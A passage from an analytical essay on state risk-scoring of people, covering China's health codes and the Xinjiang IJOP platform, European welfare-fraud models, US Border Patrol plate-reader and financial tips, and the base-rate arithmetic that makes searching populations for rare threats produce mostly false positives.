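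A health code was a person-based prediction that estimated the risk that its holder was infected. The rules differed by region, and local authorities did not fully publish them, so outsiders could not check how accurate the codes were. Accurate or not, the codes let officials quickly restrict anyone's movement.

In June 2022, officials in Henan province used Covid-19 health codes against protesting bank customers. Four rural banks there had frozen deposits in April, and customers from all over China began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Many found that their codes had turned red, although they had not been near an outbreak. Some had never left home and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that another customer sent them.

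After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary commission investigated and found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Zhengzhou and 871 were not in the city. The commission punished five officials for acting without authority, and two of them lost their posts. The depositors returned in July and held a large protest outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank, where men in plain clothes attacked them.

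The officials knew who the depositors were and entered a false health status for them, so a more accurate infection model would not have protected anyone. The abuse came to light because the victims were numerous, knew one another and could see that a red code made no medical sense. If officials had turned the codes of a few dozen activists red during a real outbreak, the abuse would have been very hard to prove. China dropped most health-code checks in December 2022.

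### Scoring people who claim benefits

European welfare agencies have used scores more narrowly, to decide whose claims to check. The worst outcome was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which widespread false accusations brought down the cabinet. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax office used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and that officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. The officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

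The greatest damage came after the selection. The tax office often stopped payments while it investigated, and it could demand a whole year's benefit back because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It also classified many parents as guilty of intent or gross negligence, which prevented them from paying in instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019. The number of victims is a poor measure of the model's precision, because many parents came under suspicion in other ways, such as through an investigation of their childminding agency.

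Rotterdam's model is easier to judge because Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained it and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated those near the top. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and relationships. Some were caseworkers' subjective judgments, such as comments on a person's appearance. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score.

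The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance for the journalists, considered it little better than random guessing. If so, Rotterdam could have investigated the same number of people by lottery and found nearly as many violations, without putting young mothers and migrants at the top of the list. The city suspended the model in 2021 after its own auditors had raised concerns about bias. (Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for the same task.)

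France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010, and its monthly calculations cover households with about 32 million people. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the scoring system and published it in 2023. In those versions, having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor neighbourhood or combining work with a disability allowance raised the score.

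The agency argues that the model looks for overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the software treats poverty as evidence of dishonesty. People whose hours change every month have to declare more than people with a steady salary, so they make more errors. The model could therefore be accurate and still send most inspectors to the poorest households. Greater accuracy would not settle whether that is fair, especially as checks can involve visiting homes and examining bank accounts.

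The error figure is clearer in Britain, where records that the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2024 showed that a government system for checking housing benefit had been wrong about roughly two-thirds of the claims it flagged as high-risk over three years, leading to unnecessary checks on some 200,000 people. A hit rate of one in three would be excellent for a burglary forecast and may be quite good for choosing audits, but whether it is acceptable depends on how the checks affect the people wrongly flagged.

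### Social scoring or audit selection

Social scoring can be distinguished from an ordinary audit by its effect on people who get a high score but have done nothing wrong. An audit leaves them where they started, while under social scoring the rating itself puts them at a disadvantage.

By this test, the French and British systems are mainly audit selection, since officials are supposed to find an error before they reduce a benefit. Rotterdam's system was also meant for audit selection, but its score depended partly on a caseworker's view of someone's appearance, which makes it more like Meritown than a tax audit. The Dutch childcare system started as audit selection and became much closer to social scoring once officials could stop a family's payments on suspicion alone.

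Critics of welfare scoring say the test is too lenient because an audit is itself a penalty. Their objection has merit when the same people are audited repeatedly. A single mother who has to explain her bank statements every year is burdened by her score even if she is cleared each time. An agency can reduce this burden by continuing payments during an audit, waiting a while before auditing someone again after a clean result, and looking for money it owes people as well as money they owe. These steps also matter legally, since the European Union now prohibits some forms of social scoring and a Dutch court had already stopped SyRI, another welfare-fraud system, in 2020.

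A European government's list can be more secret than a Chinese one. A Chinese debtor on the court blacklist can normally trace his listing to a judgment and get off the list by paying. The Dutch tax office kept a register of about 270,000 people with possible links to fraud, and most of them did not know they were on it. Some had trouble getting a payment plan because they were listed.

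## Acting against people before any offence

Police and security agencies keep lists of people who have attracted suspicion without committing a known offence. People on these lists may be searched at the roadside or detained in a camp, whereas parents on the Dutch tax office's fraud register could lose money but were not detained for being on it. Leaks and lawsuits have exposed two such police and security programmes in unusual detail, one in the Xinjiang region of north-west China and the other on American highways.

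### The platform in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, officials use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help decide whom to investigate and detain. In March 2016 its maker, the state-owned military contractor CETC, announced a government contract for a program that would collate data on people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. The government had real violence to respond to, such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. But in late 2016 it began detaining people en masse, and by credible estimates it came to hold up to a million in "political education" camps.

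Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that officers use to communicate with it. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a November 2017 copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Without a password, they could recreate many of the app's screens and menus but saw no real data. They also never saw the central system that sends officers their tasks.

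That central system collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints and the visitor logs of housing compounds and schools. Officials add more by hand, often during home visits that families apparently cannot refuse. They enter a person's height, blood type, religious and political status, and car colour, all linked to a national identity number. The system appears to cover everyone in Xinjiang, whatever their ethnicity.

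Alerts come from comparing these records with each other or with what the system treats as normal.

| Record | What triggers an alert | Explanations an officer can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter | Unusually high use | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation |
| Identity check at a petrol station | The person buying fuel is not the car's registered owner | Borrowed, rented, hired, bought or sold |
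| Car's location | The system has lost track of the car | Under repair, unused, lent, sold, outside Xinjiang |
| Identity card's location | The system has lost track of the card | Work, school, hospital, travel, criminal detention, political education |
| Border records | The person has been abroad "too long" | Study, business, tourism, other |

One explanation for a missing identity card is that its owner is in a political education camp. The platform could therefore send an officer to look for someone other officials had already detained.

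An officer receives each alert through the app as an "investigative mission". The officer visits the person or their relatives, asks for an explanation and fills in a form. For some missions he also records the person's bank account, car and family members, and whether they use any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, which include WhatsApp, Skype and many programs for getting around censorship. He then reports whether the police should investigate further. The app also scores officials, so his superiors can see how many tasks he has completed.

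Many of the people investigated have done nothing unusual themselves. The app prompts officers to investigate the relatives of anyone who opened a new phone account, left the country three days ago or lost contact with the authorities. Chicago's first list also used links between people, but these were links to homicide victims, and researchers could check whether they predicted a death. Human Rights Watch found no equivalent check in Xinjiang.

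A few of the triggers could conceivably be connected with violence. Heavy electricity use might come from a workshop making weapons, which is presumably why tools appear on the form. In 2017, researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police published an article on using electricity consumption to predict how great a threat someone posed. The app's instructions to pay special attention to people who seldom use their front door, or who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm", are harder to explain. Those are two of the 36 "person types" that officers can assign.

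Most of the platform seems to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. It mainly flags anomalies, though its makers advertised it as prediction. The central system may do more sophisticated analysis that isn't visible in the app.

The consequences range from extra checks to detention. The platform sends warnings to checkpoints in real time, and authorities may confine people to their home district, ban them from public places or stop them leaving China. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them that new phones came with the app in the country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt to prove he had bought his there. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

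### The people on the Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees" records officials' reasons for detaining people whom the platform had selected. An anonymous source in Xinjiang provided it in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses it. The list names more than 2,000 people from part of Aksu prefecture, about half of them women. For each person it gives the date of detention, the batch in which the platform selected them and the reason, usually in a sentence or two.

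Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. The platform had flagged another woman, whom researchers call Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries". The evidence in her entry was four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. When researchers called the number, Ms T's sister answered. She said police had questioned Ms T about her at around the time of the detention. She said she had since heard that Ms T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

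Most people on the list attracted attention because of whom they knew, called, travelled with or were related to. Others had studied the Quran without permission, worn a veil, used a file-sharing app or switched their phones off repeatedly. Officials detained one man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. One woman's entry lists a trip to the city of Kashgar and a night in Hotan, both in 2013. Officials labelled some people simply "generally untrustworthy", and in some cases the reason given was their youth.

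Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not allege that any of these people had committed, plotted or supported violence. About one in five of them had supposedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

The list includes only people whom officials detained, so it doesn't show what proportion of flagged people officers cleared, which might be large. It does show how little it took for officials to detain someone after a flag. Officials had not accused most of these people of anything that most countries would treat as a crime, so they were not false positives in the ordinary sense.

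Quotas made the selection worse. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that police first arrested people who spread terrorist videos, joined riots or funded a militant group. Later, the official said, every area had a quota, and officers met it by arresting people who were drunk or lazy, or who argued with their neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. A quota in effect lowers the threshold for arrest until enough people are above it, so even a good model would select more and more harmless people.

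The same official said that he and his colleagues eventually faked many of the checks. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields, wait for him to say yes and report that all was well. This probably spared some people from detention. It also filled the platform with records of investigations that had hardly taken place, so any model later trained or tested on those records would be using partly false data.

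China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials made these decisions alone and gave the detainees no access to lawyers or a trial. According to one man's entry, suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated", a standard that effectively required him to prove his innocence.

Officials also used the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In Turpan, they used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The app and the list date from the height of the detention campaign, so they aren't evidence of how Xinjiang's police work today.

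### What China has bought, proposed and researched

Authorities deployed the Xinjiang platform and sent people to camps after it flagged them. Evidence from the rest of China is often weaker because it comes from contracts, patents and research projects. A contract shows that an agency paid for a product, but not that the product works, and a patent shows only that someone wanted to protect an idea.

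The clearest sign that the platform has spread is a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, which has many Hui Muslims. CETC built it for 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million), according to a procurement document from January 2020. Human Rights Watch could not find out how officials there use it.

Police have also bought software aimed at petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. The New York Times reported in 2022 that police in Tianjin had bought a system from the camera maker Hikvision that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. Petitioning is legal, though people in Meritown can lose points for it. Scoring the likelihood of a trip is a clear case of preventive repression, because it lets police stop a complaint before anyone in Beijing hears it. Chinese patents describe similar systems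 for scoring petitioners and detecting gatherings, but without evidence that anyone built or bought them, they belong in the proposed category.

Other work is at the research stage. In 2017 CETC, the Xinjiang police and researchers from the Ministry of Public Security set up a laboratory in Urumqi that gave grants to 16 recipients. Human Rights Watch concluded from the list of topics that police hoped to use phone and checkpoint data to study whom people talk to and where they go, and ultimately to predict resistance.

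Documents leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for monitoring and censoring the internet, describe work on predicting who might become a political risk. The developers had limited computing power, and the accuracy of their predictions is unknown. The leak is good evidence that they wanted to make such predictions, but much weaker evidence that a government can already do so. "Political risk" is also an even vaguer target than crime, because officials can decide afterwards what counts.

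The Financial Times has also described upgrades to China's surveillance cameras. New cameras don't necessarily involve prediction, and outsiders usually can't tell by looking at a camera which software is connected to it.

### From a licence plate to a roadside search

The US Border Patrol also looks for people whose behaviour seems abnormal, using a network of licence-plate cameras. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Associated Press reporters Tau and Burke (2025) reconstructed the programme from court files, public records and interviews with eight former officials. The programme began about a decade earlier to catch smugglers near the border and has since spread far inland.

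Roadside cameras, some of them in plastic roadwork barrels, photograph passing cars, and software turns each plate image into text linked to a location. The Border Patrol can also search plates that other agencies have collected, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through one private company, Flock Safety. An algorithm searches these records for an unusual "pattern of life", such as a quick trip to the border region or a route that seems to avoid checkpoints, and passes flagged cars to a human analyst. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines a quick trip or an attempt to avoid checkpoints.

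If the analyst also thinks the car is suspicious, an agent may tip off a local police officer. American police need a lawful reason to stop a car, and a strange route alone may not be enough, so the officer looks for a traffic violation, such as a missed turn signal, tinted windows or an air freshener hanging in front of the windscreen. The officer then questions the driver and tries to search the car. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the tip from the driver, and often from the court.

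In 2022, federal agents asked Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, to stop Alek Schott, a Houston man, on his way home from Carrizo Springs, Texas. The agents knew that Schott had driven there, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a female colleague in the morning and gone with her to a business meeting. Babb stopped him, supposedly for drifting over the line at the edge of the road. Deputies kept him there for more than an hour and found nothing in his car.

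Schott sued in June 2023. In the complaint, the Institute for Justice (2023), a non-profit law firm, argued that the stop, the frisk, the delay and the search were unconstitutional. The lawsuit revealed that the tip had reached Babb through Northwest Highway, a WhatsApp group he shared with federal agents. Babb had deleted the chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. He testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under the Texas traffic code. He also said he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in reports of such stops, a phrase that acknowledges a tip without revealing who sent it.

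On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable (Institute for Justice, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program*, 2026). According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury did not decide whether the Border Patrol may keep flagging drivers. If Schott had committed the violation, his case would have been much harder to win, even with the same algorithm and the same tip.

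In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving through Kingsville, Texas, for a small company that carries furniture, clothes and other belongings to families in Mexico. At the Border Patrol's request, a local officer stopped him for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer explained that customers usually paid in cash.

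Prosecutors never charged him, and they dropped an attempt to seize the money, truck and trailer. The company's owner, Luis Barrios, estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. The search found nothing illegal in the truck, which should have weakened the original suspicion, but the driver went to jail because officers treated the cash as a new reason for suspicion.

### How often the flags are right

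Former officials disagree about whether the method works. One who worked on it in California told the Associated Press that, once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, it found contraband 85% of the time. Another, from a different part of the Border Patrol, said he knew of no successful seizure based solely on licence-plate patterns.

They could both be telling the truth. The first man may have counted only the cars he selected after an analyst's review, using clues besides the route. The second was talking about cases with no such clues. If so, the 85% measures an experienced agent's judgment as much as it measures the algorithm, and we can infer little from it about what happens when a less experienced agent gets the same flag.

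At the roadside, however, after finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this as an admission that most of the department's searches find nothing suspicious. Babb may have been speaking loosely to calm an angry driver, so his remark is no more reliable as a statistic than the 85%.

To settle the question, the Border Patrol would have to publish how many cars it flagged, how many of those police stopped and how many contained contraband. It has published none of these figures, and reporters can't reconstruct them from court files. A driver whom police release after a fruitless search usually leaves no court record, while a driver with a boot full of drugs does. (How accurate such flags could be also depends on how few drivers are smugglers.)

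A former official described the system as a more sophisticated version of what agents had always done, which was to develop hunches about smugglers' routes and then find a legal basis for a stop. This is the programme's best defence, since smugglers have to use roads and the courts have generally allowed police to record plates on public ones. But an agent with a hunch can watch only the road in front of him, while the cameras let the agency apply the hunch to millions of drivers, including many who never go near the border.

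US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional limits. It won't describe how the programme works, citing national security. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to keep its hidden cameras out of court, which would prevent a judge from examining the method. After the investigation appeared, Senator Markey wrote to CBP about the hidden cameras and the use of pretexts for stops. He warned of "unchecked government power" in the letter, which is quoted in OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

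### Bank records and visas

The Border Patrol also analyses people's finances. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) identified units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in the regions around Spokane, Washington, near Canada, and Laredo, Texas, near Mexico. The teams pass information to local police about people who are not suspected of any specific crime.

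One of those people was Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana one night in May 2026. A highway patrol sergeant stopped him for a partly obstructed licence plate and told him so. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence. They also found cannabis products, which Olson said he was taking home to Wisconsin from the licensed farm in California where he worked, and he was later charged with possession with intent to distribute.

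Olson learned about the tip only because the prosecution had to share its evidence with him. That evidence included a document in which a Border Patrol agent, Matthew Phelps, said he had found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* adds that Phelps had also reviewed Olson's earlier arrests. Any prediction may therefore have relied partly on them, and nobody outside the agency can tell how much the financial data contributed.

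The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* suggests that the reporting found no case in which the teams identified someone who had already committed a crime. Olson's case does not fit that claim well, because the tip suggested possible drug trafficking and he had drugs in his car. Critics have a stronger argument against the secrecy, because the same method would have led to the same stop if his car had been empty, and Olson would then have had no trial and no document.

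In a statement quoted by The New Republic, CBP said its "intelligence-informed analysis" helps it allocate resources and identify threats, and is consistent with the law and privacy protections. It argued that disclosing its methods could endanger agents and compromise investigations. This argument has some force for details that smugglers could use, such as a camera's location or the exact size of a payment that triggers a flag. It is a much weaker justification for CBP's refusal to say whether agents get a warrant. The agency had still not explained how it obtained the financial records when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, published *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* in October 2026.

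A separate American programme looks at opinions instead of routes or payments. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials wanted to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and cancel their visas. To do this well, software has to distinguish support for Hamas from support for Palestinians, often in a short post that may be sarcastic or a quotation. Students can be flagged without committing a crime, and those flagged by mistake can lose the right to stay in the country.

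### Xinjiang and the American highways compared

The Chinese and American programmes share some techniques, including plate readers, travel records and rules about what is normal, but their effects on people are very different.

| | Xinjiang platform | Border Patrol programme |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Countering separatism, terrorism and extremism | Catching smugglers of drugs and people |
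| Who is watched | Everyone in the region | Millions of drivers |
| Consequences of a flag | Home visits, limits on movement, indefinite detention | A stop, questioning and a search, sometimes arrest or seizure of cash |
| Chance to go to court | Practically none for detainees | Real, if the person learns of the tip |

The difference in purpose affects how people can clear themselves. A search can clear someone suspected of carrying drugs, but no search of a house or phone can prove that someone is loyal. Babb therefore had to let Schott drive home after finding no drugs in his car, while officials in Xinjiang held people until they considered them reformed.

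If the estimate of up to a million detainees is right, as many as one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims were detained, though the platform did not select all of them. Nobody outside the American government knows how many drivers the Border Patrol has flagged. Schott guesses that there are a thousand people like him for every one who sues. The agency could easily produce an official count to test that guess.

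Schott's verdict came more than four years after the stop. It depended on free lawyers, a recovered WhatsApp chat and a jury that did not believe the alleged traffic violation had happened. Such a lawsuit is a poor safeguard for an ordinary driver, but it is far more than anyone on the Aksu list had. According to Human Rights Watch, people in China have occasionally sued the police for collecting their biometric data, but the outcomes are unclear.

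The difference in purpose between the Xinjiang and American systems may be the easiest one to lose. Officials in Xinjiang began vetting job applicants with cameras and data the police already had, and American police have equipment that would work as well for monitoring political activity as for detecting smuggling. Gizmodo cites a report that Flock showed police in a webinar how to monitor a "No Kings" protest by combining its plate readers with live video and other police databases. As long as the Border Patrol keeps its criteria secret, drivers cannot know whether attending a protest could become one of them.

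## The arithmetic of searching a population for rare threats

The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare the target is as well as on how accurate the software is. If one driver in 100,000 is a smuggler, even an excellent detector will mostly stop innocent drivers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) builds an argument about dictatorships on this fact. It describes the autocrat's "calibration dilemma", in which any threshold for treating someone as a risk will either sweep in innocent people or miss opponents.

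The argument has three premises. Active opponents are a tiny fraction of any population, so nearly everyone a system scans is harmless. People who know that the state is watching change their behaviour, so old patterns go out of date. And officials distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can help a state identify a person it already suspects, but they think better AI cannot remove the dilemma when the state is searching through millions of people whom nobody suspects yet.

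### Ten threats in a million people

In their example, a state scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is 99% accurate. Suppose this means it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. On average it flags 9.9 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so about 0.1% of the people it flags are real threats.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any test:

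P(threat | flag) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate (0.00001), s is recall (0.99), and q is the false-positive rate (0.01), the share of harmless people whom the system flags. The numerator is the share of the population who are threats and are flagged. The denominator adds the much larger share who are harmless and are flagged.

The rule is easier to follow in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by s/q, which is 99. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 1,010. For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the state would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

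Some tests are far better than that. As Pollanen (2025) points out in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a standard DNA profile matches the wrong person about once in a trillion comparisons, so a search through a million profiles will almost never produce a false match. A search for rare targets can therefore work if the test is accurate enough, but behaviour identifies people much less well than DNA does.

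A state would still get false alerts if it flagged only people who matched many indicators at once. Pollanen imagines a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, so that an innocent person matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵, but the chance of matching *any* 15 or more is 0.0226%, because there are so many ways to reach 15. In a city of a million, a system that flags everyone with at least 15 matches would produce about 226 false alerts.

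Collecting more data can increase the number of false alerts. If the state doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the same calculation gives more than 80,000 false alerts. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but real threats would also have to match more indicators to be detected. The errors also fall unevenly. In another of Pollanen's examples, people in one neighbourhood are four times as likely to match each indicator because the state watches them more closely, and they draw about 23 times as many false alerts. Pollanen had no data from a working surveillance system, and the exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that indicators match independently. Real indicators tend to overlap, which usually means more false alerts.

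The US National Security Agency met the same problem in Pakistan. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012, describes an attempt to find couriers by scanning about 55 million phone identities for similar patterns of use. The NSA had only seven known examples. Its analysts held back each one in turn, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one from 100,000 random Pakistani users. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random users. Applied to all 55 million, that would be about 99,000 false positives, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

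If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the software's precision would have been about 0.5%. Nobody knew the true number, and the miss rate was little more than a guess because it was based on seven cases. Rare threats are hard to find partly because there are so few examples to learn from.

### Checking only the top of the list

If the system gives each person a score, officials can rank everyone and check only as many of the highest-scoring people as they have staff for, rather than act on all 10,000 flags. In a favourable case, the scores of threats and of harmless people follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a threshold midway between them classifies 99% of each group correctly. Ranking then seems to make the ten threats in a million much easier to find.

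| People checked, from the top | Threats found | Innocent people checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,010 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 991 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 8.2 | 92 | 8% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 13 | 34% |

With a hundred interviews, the police would find eight of the ten threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian's example treats every flag alike, so it may greatly understate what a good ranking can do.

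But the table assumes that almost no harmless person has an extreme score, and real populations include journalists, aid workers and eccentrics, who may have one. With a weaker test, raising the threshold misses most of the threats. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered 10,000 American government employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector somewhat more accurate than the evidence supports. A low threshold would flag eight spies along with 1,598 loyal employees. A high threshold would flag only 39 loyal employees, raising precision from 0.5% to 5%, but would miss eight of the ten spies.

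The Chicago model of shooting victims gives a more realistic idea of what to expect from ranking people by their records. Most of the people it ranked highest were not shot during the study, even though shooting victims were hundreds of times as common in that population as threats are in the example.

### A second and a third test

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". Yet a state can change it by testing people more than once. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, gives the precision after n positive results from independent tests of equal quality:

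precision = sⁿπ / (sⁿπ + qⁿ(1 − π))

A second test would clear all but 100 of the 10,000 innocent people, and a third would clear all but one. Precision would rise from 0.1% to 9% and then to 91%, and the three tests together would still catch 97% of the threats. Doctors likewise follow a positive HIV test with a different kind of test.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a harmless person who fails one test is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the next. This can be far from true. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined results from 1,299 patients without bowel cancer who had taken the same stool test twice. The first test was wrongly positive for 129 of them. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of the 129 would have tested positive again, but 63 did, because whatever caused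 the first error was often still present at the second test.

When errors are correlated, the chance that two tests both flag a harmless person is

q₁q₂ + c

where c is the covariance, a measure of how far the errors occur together. The correlation among the healthy patients was 0.48. With the same correlation in the million-person example, the second test would leave about 4,850 innocent people instead of 100, and precision would be 0.2% instead of 9%.

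Further tests may not help either. Suppose 1,000 of the million are harmless but look like threats in every record the state holds, as a reporter who talks to dissidents for a living might. No number of tests on those records will clear them, so precision cannot get much above 1%.

Security agencies are likely to have this problem, because their tests often use the same phone, travel and bank records. Buying the second test from another company may not solve it. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Better AI could therefore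 make each test more accurate while making a second test less useful as a check on the first.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 past events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation is therefore a poor measure of how alike the models are, but it is still a problem for a state that wants independent predictions of what someone will do next year.

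For a second test to be independent of the first, it usually needs a new kind of evidence, such as a search of a suspected smuggler's car. Doctors who screen for rare diseases often have a more accurate second test, but the National Research Council found nothing comparable to follow a failed lie-detector test.

In European air passenger screening, the law requires a person to review each match before passing it on. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would still produce 500,000 false positives a year in the European Union. If each review took five minutes, about 25 full-time staff could handle them all, which is a manageable workload. It is much less clear what an official could learn in five minutes from the same booking record that produced the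 match.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that any imperfect test involves a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. But the trade-off is milder when each test adds more new information, and a state with good independent evidence could make it quite mild.

### When people and officials respond

The arithmetic so far assumes that threats do not adapt to the search. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People often shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

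In the million-person example, suppose half the threats change their habits until they look like everyone else. The system now finds about five threats instead of ten, and precision falls by half. The total number of flags hardly changes, because nearly all of them were already false. Officials who look only at the number of flags would not notice that the system had got worse.

Adapting to avoid detection also hinders opponents' own work. An organiser who stops contacting people is harder to detect, but he also organises less. Goodhart's law is therefore a good reason to expect detection to get worse, but a weaker reason to expect the opposition to benefit.

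Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression hide their views, which leaves less useful information for training AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes results from an earlier version of the paper, which studied AI for censorship. The AI was less accurate where there was more repression, and the problem was worse during crises. More data did not easily fix it, but data from free countries helped. Censorship software judges posts rather than people, so this is only indirect evidence about finding dissidents. It does suggest that a dictator can use data from free countries to make up for some of what people at home don't say.

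To choose a sensible threshold, a ruler needs to know how many earlier flags were correct, but he has to rely on officers who want to look effective and companies that want to sell him more software. If officers fake their checks, as some did in Xinjiang, or count every detainee as a confirmed threat, the ruler may believe that precision is high when it is close to zero.

### A ruler who does not mind errors

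One objection to the whole argument is that a ruler who doesn't care about innocent people has no dilemma. He can set the threshold low and detain everyone above it. In the original example, about 1,010 innocent people are flagged for every real threat. Detaining them all makes sense to a ruler who considers missing one opponent more than 1,010 times as bad as wrongly detaining one person. The mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that some governments will accept errors on that scale.

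Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false positives waste effort and provoke a backlash. The wasted effort seems bearable if the checks are brief. If each check takes one officer a working day, 10,000 checks would occupy about 45 officers for a year, which a city of a million could probably manage. Detaining 10,000 people would be a far greater burden.

The better reply is that wrongful detentions can create new opponents, which matters even to a ruler with no conscience. If one in 1,000 wrongful detentions turns the detainee or a relative into an active opponent, 10,000 of them create ten new threats, as many as the state had at the start. Fear may keep those relatives quiet, so the argument depends on how people actually respond.

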